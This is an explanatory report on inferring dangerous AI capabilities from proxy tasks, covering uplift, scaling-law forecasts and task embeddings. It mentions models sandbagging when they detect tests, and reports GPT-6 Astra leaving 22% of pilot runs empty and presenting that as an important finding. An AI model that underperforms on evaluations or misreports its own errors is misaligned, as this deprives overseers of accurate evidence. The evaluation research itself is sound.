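# Inferring Dangerous AI Capabilities from Performance on Safer Stand-in Tasks

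## Why evaluators test stand-ins for dangerous tasks

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test major new models for abilities that could contribute to mass harm. For example, they test whether a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Nobody is allowed to test this directly by giving novices the model and a laboratory, because any novice who succeeded would have a dangerous virus. Evaluators at AI companies, government institutes and independent groups instead measure performance on a safer task and use the results to infer whether the model could help with the dangerous one.

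Inferring dangerous capabilities from safer tasks often leaves doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September, describes a threshold that a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had scores from automated tests and ratings from expert testers, but still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, and it chose to treat Mythos 5.1 as though it did.

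### What rules out a direct test

For viruses, the barrier to direct testing is safety, because a pathogen made for a test can escape or infect its maker as easily as one made for an attack. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, distinguish biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse, from biosafety, which concerns accidental exposure and release. A trial with novices would fail on both counts, because beginners would be handling the pathogen and those who succeeded would know how to make it again.

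Some tests would wrong the people in them. Testing whether a model can run a political manipulation campaign on real voters, for example, would mean trying to manipulate people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic used simulated targets instead. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because scores had reached the test's ceiling and partly because the targets were not human.

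Law and secrecy prevent other tests. A company may not legally produce certain imagery to learn whether its model can, and it cannot check a model's answers about bomb design against classified data. Since February 2024 Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff worked in a top secret environment to "red team" the models, that is, to try to draw dangerous answers out of them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that it runs no nuclear tests of its own, receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the NNSA, and does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the tests were or how the models did.

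Secrecy forced the NNSA and Anthropic to use a stand-in even when they built a safeguard together, a classifier that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in these cases and flagged nothing harmless. On real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. Anthropic judged that the classifier still worked well, but the artificial cases were clear-cut and had not exposed this error.

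Such arrangements also depend on politics. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The following week, Salem (2026) wrote in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the dispute could affect the nuclear work.

### The basic terms

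The target task is the dangerous task that evaluators want to know about but do not carry out. A proxy task is a safer task they measure instead, hoping that performance on it predicts performance on the target task. If the target task is making a dangerous virus, a proxy task might be answering written questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models to compare their scores. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability, through careful prompts, access to tools such as web search, and sometimes extra training.

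Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

If people complete 20% of a task's steps with the model and 10% without it, U is 2. A rise from 1% to 2% also gives a U of 2, so the ratio means little without the two percentages. When the unaided group scores zero, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. They also recommend testing the model alone, to see whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its output. U also depends on what counts as "ordinary resources". Anthropic compares its models with the tools people had in 2023, when it first published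 its safety policy.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance on a different task. A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. For example, shoe size predicts reading skill fairly well among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it does not measure reading skill. Among adults, it predicts reading skill poorly.

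Evaluators usually report predictive validity as a correlation or R². Suppose five home cooks take a ten-question baking quiz and then each bake a loaf, which judges rate out of ten.

| Cook | Quiz score | Loaf rating | Rating predicted from quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5.0 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| E | 10 | 9 | 8.0 |

The average rating is 5. Someone who knew nothing about the quiz could guess 5 for every cook, and the squared errors would add up to 30. The last column gives the predictions of the straight line that best fits the data (half a point, plus three quarters of a point for each correct answer), and its squared errors add up to only 7.5. R² is the share of the squared error that the line removes, which is 1 − 7.5/30 = 0.75. The correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is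 the square root of R², about 0.87.

A line fitted to five cooks will look more accurate on those five than it really is, so the out-of-sample R², which is calculated on cooks not used in the fitting, is a fairer measure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy task should reach an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 on similar tasks before evaluators extend its results to a dangerous one. This is a low bar, because a proxy that barely clears it still leaves about three quarters of the squared error.

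### From a score to harm

Evaluators make four inferences to get from a proxy score to a conclusion about harm. They infer that the score reflects an ability, that the ability carries over to the target task, that performance on that task would be useful to a real person, and that this usefulness would lead to actual harm.

A test score can understate or overstate a model's ability. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from a group that writes biological tests for AI models, treats most scores as lower bounds, because a motivated user with time and money can often get more out of a model than a standard test does. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Refusals also hide ability, so Anthropic runs many of its weapons tests on "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the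 training that makes it refuse. Scores are too high when the answers have leaked into the training data and the model recalls them. SecureBio adds that once a score decides which rules apply to a company, the company has a motive to keep that score down while the model's ability grows.

Construct validity matters most in the step from ability to target task. A multiple-choice test on textbook biology may measure quite different skills from those needed to coach a person through weeks of laboratory work. Anthropic has come to doubt one of its own tests on these grounds. In that test, a model designs DNA fragments and an automatic grader scores them. Anthropic says the grader may reject some designs that would work and pass others that would not yield a functioning virus, and the company intends to drop the test. Practical usefulness can also jump while scores climb steadily. SecureBio gives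 the example of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, which spread very quickly once they were good enough for everyday programming. Nobody knows whether there is a comparable point in biology, or where it would be.

A model that performs well on the target task when an expert uses it may still be of little help to a novice. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users tended to catch these errors if they knew how to challenge the model, and otherwise carried them forward. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

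Whether a model's help leads to harm depends on facts that no test of the model contains, such as the person's intent and their access to materials and equipment. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain information but still lack the skill to use it, whereas an organised group can pool its skills, and an insider can get around checks that would stop an outsider. They conclude from the evidence so far that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. Anthropic said in its report on Opus 4.6 that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

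Uncertainty compounds along such a chain, so an evaluator who is 80% sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The remaining 59% chance that at least one step fails is not evidence of safety, because some failures, especially weak elicitation, make a model look less dangerous than it is.

### New models and new tasks

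Discussions of proxy tasks often conflate two prediction problems. The first is predicting how a new model will perform on a task that evaluators have already measured with other models. The second is predicting performance on a task that nobody has measured with any model.

The first problem is that models change faster than evaluators can run trials with people. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse. They propose fitting a formula to the results for older models and using it to forecast a new model's uplift from its scores on public benchmarks. Evaluators would then run new trials only for spot checks and when the forecast passes a preset limit. SecureBio has a similar idea, which it calls "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate clinical outcomes. Evaluators can check such a formula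 by leaving out a model whose result they know, predicting that result from the other models, and comparing the two.

Evaluators can't check a prediction about a task that nobody has ever run, because there is no known result to compare it with. They can only show that their method works on tasks that are safe to run, and then argue that the dangerous task is similar enough for the method to work there too. A high R² for predicting new models' scores on a known task does not support that argument, because it describes how models differ on one task, not how tasks differ from each other. The question of the novice and the virus requires a prediction about a new task, which is harder. Observational scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's score on one task from its scores on others, deal mainly with new models. Task embeddings are an attempt to deal with new tasks. They describe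 each task as a list of numbers, so that evaluators can calculate how close two tasks are.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators draw two kinds of inference from proxy tasks. In a rule-out inference, they conclude that a model cannot perform the target task because it failed an easier proxy task. In a rule-in inference, they conclude that the model can perform the target task because it passed the proxy task. Someone who cannot boil an egg cannot run a restaurant kitchen, but being able to boil an egg is little evidence that a person could run one. The rule-out inference holds only if the proxy task really is easier than the target task and the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities well.

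Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4.6 were rule-out tests. The company stressed that passing such a test does not show that a model has the dangerous ability, only that the test can no longer rule it out. Anthropic had already faced this problem with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, and introduced stricter protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop weapons.

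Wrongly clearing a dangerous model can do far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. A false alarm costs the company money and hinders legitimate biologists, while a wrong all-clear means a dangerous model is released without protections. If a wrong all-clear is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, it makes sense to restrict a model as soon as the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about one in a thousand. The developer would then need very strong evidence that a model is safe before releasing it without protections.

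Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. They also reject treating "no significant difference" as reassurance, since small trials often find no significant difference even when a real one exists. A claim of safety should instead rest on an equivalence test, which checks whether the data confine the effect to a range the researchers set in advance.

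### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four levels. The lowest is theoretical argument, which includes reasoning from the history of failed weapons programmes, expert interviews and forecasting exercises. These arguments started the field and brought in its first funding, but they seldom persuade anyone who doubts that skill in one domain carries over to another.

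A benchmark for testing models costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on each new model. SecureBio compares such tests to the laboratory studies that come before clinical trials of a drug, but concedes that the link between scores and potential for harm is poorly understood. SecureBio writes these tests and so has a stake in their reputation, although it ranks another kind of evidence above them.

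In a human trial, some participants have an AI model and others do not. A good trial costs millions of dollars, and SecureBio considers only one so far, by the research group Active Site, to have been large enough. Trials directly measure whether people benefit from the model, which a benchmark cannot do. But the participants still work on harmless tasks, so evaluators must infer results on the target task from results on the proxy task. A badly designed trial can also miss a real effect, and readers may then mistake its result for proof that there is no risk.

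Actual incidents and near misses would be the strongest evidence that a model is dangerous. Even these might be inconclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attack would have failed without AI. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help, which would make the model's contribution hard to prove. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took years, even though investigators didn't have to determine what a chatbot had contributed.

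## Observational scaling laws: predicting strong models from weaker ones

Benchmark scores are easy to collect, and by 2024 researchers had published them for many models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about a hundred of these models to predict how well strong models would do at a task from the results of weaker ones. They called their formulas observational scaling laws because they fitted them to existing models rather than training new ones. Those models are long out of date, but later forecasters have built on the method.

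### Why training compute is not enough

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The usual measure of resources is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training took. Researchers train one design at several sizes and plot error against compute on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a straight line:

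log E = a log C + b

E is the model's error, C is its training compute, and a and b are numbers that researchers choose to make the line fit. Since a is negative, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same factor.

The line holds only within a model family, a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. Most public families have three to five members, which is very few points for fitting a line. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasts from a single family usually needed at least five models and were unreliable even then. Qwen1.5 and OPT, for example, each gave an accurate forecast for one task and a poor one for another.

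Pooling the families would give far more points, but families differ too much in what they get out of their compute. These five models are from the paper's own data:

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | MMLU (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (common sense) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 31% | 76% | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 23 | 58% | 75% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 44% | 78% | 13% |
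| Code Llama 7B | 106 | 31% | 61% | 34% |
| Llama 2 70B | 840 | 70% | 87% | 30% |

Training BLOOM took about 17 times as much compute as training Phi-2, yet Phi-2 scored nearly twice as high on general knowledge and four times as high on programming. This is partly because Phi-2's developers used training text generated by other models, and Phi-2's compute figure excludes the compute used to generate that text.

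Code Llama 7B is Llama 2 7B with extra training on code. It is much better at programming than the original but worse on knowledge, so a single number can't describe how they differ. Ruan and colleagues hypothesized that scores for a few abilities would be enough to describe any model, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

### Principal components

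To test this, they collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have had no further training to follow instructions. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, science questions, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

Principal component analysis summarises such a table with fewer columns. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a dot on a graph with one score on each axis. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud running from bottom left to top right. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that direction is its first principal component. The next component is its position along the direction, at right angles to the first, with the most remaining spread. The same arithmetic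 works for eight benchmarks, where the cloud has eight dimensions.

The spread, or variance, of the dots is the sum of their squared distances from their average. If most of the variance lies along one or two directions, a researcher can describe each model by its position along those directions and ignore the others without losing much information.

Across the 77 models, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. The second contrasts mathematics and coding with everything else, and they call it reasoning. They interpret the third as programming.

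### The formula

A model's positions along the three components make up its capability vector, S. Three equations connect it to everything else. (Ruan and colleagues write them for error rates, and the versions here are for scores.)

S = γB

S ≈ θ log C + ν

Y ≈ (1 − h) + h σ(β·S + α)

In the first equation, B is the list of the model's benchmark scores, each minus the average across all models for that benchmark, and γ is the set of weights from the principal component analysis.

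The second relates capability to training compute, C. The numbers θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently each family uses compute. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the compute by ten always adds the same amount to S. Within each family that Ruan and colleagues could check, this straight line fitted the first component with an R² above 0.9. It fitted the other two components less well.

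The last equation gives Y, the model's score on the task that researchers want to predict. The product β·S is a weighted sum of the three components, with weights β, and α is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), called the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat while models are too weak for the task, rises steeply, and flattens again near a perfect score. The number h sets a floor for tasks on which guessing earns some points. In most fits h was 1, which puts the floor at zero.

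The weights in β and the constant α are the same for all model families, so a researcher can fit them using every model tested on the task. The researcher can then use a model's public benchmark scores to predict its performance on the task, even if its training compute is secret, as GPT-4's was.

### A worked example

Suppose five models have each taken a reading quiz and an arithmetic quiz and tried to plan 100 train journeys that each require several changes of train. All the numbers in this example are invented.

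| Model | Reading | Arithmetic | S | Journeys planned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | −40 | 2% |
| B | 34% | 32% | −20 | 5% |
| C | 50% | 45% | 0 | 12% |
| D | 58% | 64% | 20 | 27% |
| E | 78% | 74% | 40 | 50% |

The average scores are 50 for reading and 45 for arithmetic. Principal component analysis gives a first component of

S = 0.6 × (reading − 50) + 0.8 × (arithmetic − 45)

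For model E this is 0.6 × 28 + 0.8 × 29 = 40. The component holds 97.6% of the variance in the two quizzes, so one number per model is enough here. The sigmoid that fits the last column is

share of journeys planned correctly = σ(0.05 × S − 2)

For model E, 0.05 × 40 − 2 is 0, and σ(0) is 50%.

Now a developer releases model F, which scores 86 on reading and 93 on arithmetic but has not yet been tested on planning a journey. Its S is 0.6 × 36 + 0.8 × 48 = 60, so its predicted journey-planning score is σ(0.05 × 60 − 2) = σ(1), or about 73%. A straight line through the same five results would have predicted only 55% for F, and minus 4% for model A.

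Researchers can make a forecast even before F exists. If C, D and E belong to one family and took 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP to train, each tenfold increase in training compute has added 20 to S. A model in the same family trained with 10²⁴ FLOP should then have an S of 60.

### How well the predictions did

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested it on the 30 trained with more. They chose four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that models seemed to fail at them up to a certain size and then suddenly succeed. The tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by fitting the formula only to much weaker models and removing the school mathematics benchmark from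 S, because the answer would otherwise have been nearly obvious.

With so many models on one plot, the sudden jumps appeared as smooth, steep curves. The formula often correctly predicted where the steep part would be from models that scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from training compute or model size were much worse. Moving the dividing line between weaker and stronger models made little difference to this result, since the three components gave much lower errors in seven of eight set-ups.

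The test with GPT-4 used a different group of models, which had been trained to follow instructions, and two benchmarks for agents, AgentBench and AgentBoard. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by operating a computer. Ruan and colleagues set aside the top tenth of models on each benchmark and predicted their scores from the rest. The predictions were accurate, but they covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When they set aside a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the strong ones, which is a worse error than overestimating them if the ability is dangerous.

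Publishing a formula before the results exist is the best protection against choosing it to fit them. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, far larger than any model in the original data. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. When models answered school mathematics questions without first writing out their reasoning, the forecasts were, in the researchers' words, "a bit off", but still followed the general trend and were better than forecasts based on compute.

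One miss is especially relevant to specialist knowledge. The formula did not match the trend for transcribing words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that their eight benchmarks may not cover the skills involved. None of the eight tests practical laboratory work either.

The scores for AgentBench and AgentBoard are also averages over many tasks, which smooths out the quirks of individual tasks. Earlier work by David Owen, cited in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), found that training compute could predict a model's average score over many tasks but not its score on an individual one. An evaluator worried about a particular weapon needs to predict performance on an individual task.

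### Why the method needs results on the target task

Researchers estimate the weights β and the constant α from models' scores on the task they want to predict. In the train example, without the last column of the table, they couldn't convert model F's S of 60 into a number of journeys, because the 0.05 and the −2 came from that column. If journeys were harder and the constant were −6, the same model would plan only 5% of them correctly.

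For a dangerous target task, that column is empty. Evaluators can fill it with scores on a proxy task, such as a written virology test, and the method may then predict the next model's score on that test quite well. They still have to justify inferring performance on the target task from the test score, and the formula doesn't help with that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a formula to uplift, but this has the same limitation because the trials that measure uplift also use harmless tasks.

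The formulas that Ruan and colleagues published suggest that evaluators would be taking a risk if they borrowed the weights from a similar task. AgentBench and AgentBoard both test agents, and programming has a large positive weight in both formulas (2.63 and 3.36). General knowledge, however, has a weight of 2.34 for AgentBench and −0.10 for AgentBoard, while school mathematics has −0.42 and 2.28. The benchmarks used as inputs are so closely correlated that different weights can give similar predictions for an ordinary model. But the predictions diverge for a model with uneven abilities, such as one whose developers have kept hazardous material out of its training data.

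Having some results on the task is not enough if they are all close to zero. With a constant of −6, the five models in the example would together complete about 3 of their 500 journeys. From 3 successes an evaluator could hardly tell −6 from −5, which would give model F a 12% success rate, or from −7, which would give it 2%. Ruan and colleagues had this problem with harder benchmarks. They left out IFEval and MuSR because no existing open model had a meaningful score on them, and for some others they had to include stronger models in the fitting. Their margins of error were also wider for tasks such as the Persian questions, where few of the weaker models did better than guessing. The formula therefore becomes useful once models have begun to succeed at a task, but evaluators of dangerous abilities would like a warning before that.

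Collecting the results can be fairly cheap when the task is a benchmark. Ruan and colleagues predicted performance almost as accurately with 12 well-chosen models as with all 47, though randomly chosen models gave much worse predictions. If each result required a human trial costing millions of dollars, most evaluators couldn't afford even 12.

### One general ability, or just size?

Ruan and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that one or a few factors explain most of the differences between models. David Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of the variation in performance on two public leaderboards, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain 82% of the variation on another set of tests. Psychologists have long seen a similar pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to general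 intelligence.

If models had a general ability of this kind, proxy tasks would be more useful, because results on almost any hard test would be some evidence about performance on almost any other task. But the share of variation in scores that one factor explains depends on which models and benchmarks are included. The largest training run in the data of Ruan and colleagues took nearly 50,000 times as much compute as the smallest. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to adults would also show a very large general factor, mostly because of age. The newest models from the leading companies are much closer in size, so the general factor may well explain less of the difference between them.

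Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the first component is largely a proxy for model size, and that principal component analysis overfits the benchmarks in the table, so its components carry over poorly to other benchmarks. Kearns proposes a different model, in which size influences a set of abilities and the abilities influence the scores, with some allowance for errors in the benchmarks themselves. On data from a public leaderboard, this model predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

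The components must reflect more than size, though, because they predicted much better than size did in the tests of Ruan and colleagues. Phi-2, for example, is a small model with a high score on the first component for its size.

Kearns's worry about what the components mean is harder to dismiss. XWinograd, which tests common sense in several languages, has by far the largest weight (34.27) in the formula for three-digit subtraction. Taken literally, the formula implies that if a model gained ten percentage points on XWinograd and its other scores stayed the same, its odds of getting a subtraction right would be about 30 times better, which is implausible. The formula predicts subtraction well because of how the scores happened to be correlated in those models. It therefore has predictive validity without much construct validity, just as shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren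 without measuring it. The formula would stop working for a model trained specifically for XWinograd.

Ruan and colleagues also note that their method does not account for models that have seen a benchmark's answers in training, and that they tested it mostly with simple prompts. They did not study models given extra training for a particular task or a lot of computing time per answer, though a determined user might provide both.

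### Forecasting agents from release dates

An observational scaling law can predict a new model's score only after someone has run that model on the standard benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the scores of models that did not exist yet. They started from release date because companies no longer publish the training compute of their best models. Their method uses a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from the date, then a sigmoid to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The two capability measures they considered were the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

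They first checked how well different quantities predicted the scores of 38 existing models on six benchmarks, always fitting to older models and testing on newer ones. The typical error was about 7 percentage points with the first component, 8 with Elo, 10 with training compute and 15 with the release date alone. For the whole chain, and only for the best models of their time, they found these errors:

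| Starting point | Straight to the score | By way of Elo | By way of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

The first component did best again, even on its own. But there are few leading models to test on, and some forecasts reached only two months ahead, so these errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts made years ahead.

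For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo, because most leading models had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores. They predicted January 2026 results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. They made two forecasts for each, one assuming a simple set-up with a few basic tools and the other assuming the best published set-up.

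| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best published set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

The columns differ because of elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in the simple set-up and 62% in the best public one. That difference, within one model, is several times the typical error in the tests on older benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap for Cybench was smaller because fewer people had worked on getting good results there, which suggests that the cybersecurity forecast was too low. They also warn that progress could be faster than they predicted because nearly all their data predates models that reason at length before answering.

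The forecasts are very imprecise where data is scarce. Pimpale and colleagues had results for only eight leading models on RE-Bench, which measures research engineering in machine learning. Their best guess was that models would match its expert baseline around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a developer to plan safeguards around. All three benchmarks also already had scores from existing models, which a forbidden task would not have.

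### Index scores and real work

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model, which can hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. When Lee calculated separate scores by field, Astra had 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. An evaluator interested in software would have chosen the wrong model by relying on the overall score. The overall gap is also tiny. Two Epoch figures for Fable 5.1 differ by the same amount, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

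Epoch AI has also compared models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and marked the results against the standards it applies to human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had handed it in.

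Many of the failures were ones that benchmarks seldom catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In general, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that needed judgement. Benchmarks contain more clearly defined work because it is easier to grade, so their scores will tend to overstate how well a model does open-ended work.

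Those two October models had similar scores on the index and did equally well at the work, as someone who believes in one general ability would expect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's work, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the index. But none of the six met the standard for an employee, so it would have been wrong to infer from a high index score that a model was good enough for the job (a rule-in inference).

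Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and which model looks best depends partly on the kind of work tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on these tasks, although Kan and colleagues rated it poor at software engineering.

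## Task embeddings: calculating how close two tasks are

Researchers hope that task embeddings will help with tasks that no model has attempted, where observational scaling laws fail. A task embedding describes a task with numbers, which can be ratings of features that all tasks share, such as how much planning they need. If the embeddings of a harmless task and a dangerous one are close, results on the harmless task may be evidence about the dangerous one.

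Suppose someone rates three household tasks from 0 to 1 for how much manual skill, planning and skill with words they need.

| Task | Manual skill | Planning | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting up a shelf | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Building a shed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Writing a wedding speech | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

One way to compare two tasks is to treat them as points in space and measure the straight line between them. For the shelf and the shed, the ratings differ by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is √(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.46. Another is cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the ratings and ignores their size:

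cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a.

| Pair | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf and shed | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Shelf and speech | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Shed and speech | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The shelf and the shed have a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible, because the shed needs exactly twice as much of everything. But many people who can put up a shelf could not build a shed. Cosine similarity doesn't measure this kind of difference in difficulty, and a rule-out inference depends on knowing which task is easier.

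### Image recognition and teamwork

Machine-learning researchers have used task embeddings to decide which trained network to reuse for a new task. *Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) embedded 1,460 image-recognition tasks, such as telling species of rodent apart or recognising denim. The researchers used the same neural network for every task and retrained only its last layer. They then calculated how much the network's answers would change if each of its other parts were altered slightly. The embedding is made up of these numbers, which are larger for parts that matter more to the task. Tasks involving closely related species mostly had similar embeddings, and the task of recognising jeans was close to those of recognising denim and ripped clothes.

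Achille and colleagues then tried to choose the best network for each new task from a collection of specialists. For the animal and plant tasks, they first chose the specialist whose training task was closest to the new one. This gave 43% more errors than the best possible choice, while a general-purpose network gave only 30% more. The closest training task was often too simple to produce a good specialist. When they changed the measure to favour specialists trained on complex tasks, the excess fell to 10%. The new measure is asymmetric, so the distance from task A to task B can differ from the distance from B to A. On a wider mix of tasks, specialists chosen with the original measure beat the general-purpose network, but those chosen with the asymmetric measure did better.

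Researchers still use such embeddings, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tests a way to calculate them with less compute. However, the embeddings predict whether training on one task helps with another, which is different from whether a score on one task predicts a score on another.

Research on teamwork comes closer to that. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether groups outperform individuals, and most had tested only one or a few tasks. *The Task Space*, a 2026 study, rates 102 tasks from earlier experiments on 24 features, such as whether a task has a demonstrably correct answer and how much creativity it takes. Crowdworkers supplied nearly all the ratings. The researchers then had 1,231 people do 20 of the tasks, alone or in groups. They fitted a formula to the results for 15 tasks and used it to predict how groups would compare with individuals on the other five.

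In the comparison with the best individual, predictions from the 24 features had a typical error of 0.28, where 1 means that the group and the individual scored the same. A formula based on a traditional classification of tasks had an error of 0.37, no better than ignoring the task. The features therefore gave an out-of-sample R² of roughly 0.4. This is good evidence that ratings can predict results on new tasks, although only five tasks were tested, all of them laboratory exercises.

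The experiment also shows how much depends on the choice of features. Constructing words and writing advertisements both take creativity, but groups beat their best member only at constructing words. The researchers think this is because anyone can check whether a word exists, whereas groups get caught up in discussing whether an advertisement is appealing. They had included features for this difference. They also suggest looking for a missing feature when tasks with the same ratings produce different results. A forbidden task has no results to compare, so a missing feature could go unnoticed.

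### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. It rates individual questions rather than whole tasks, on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

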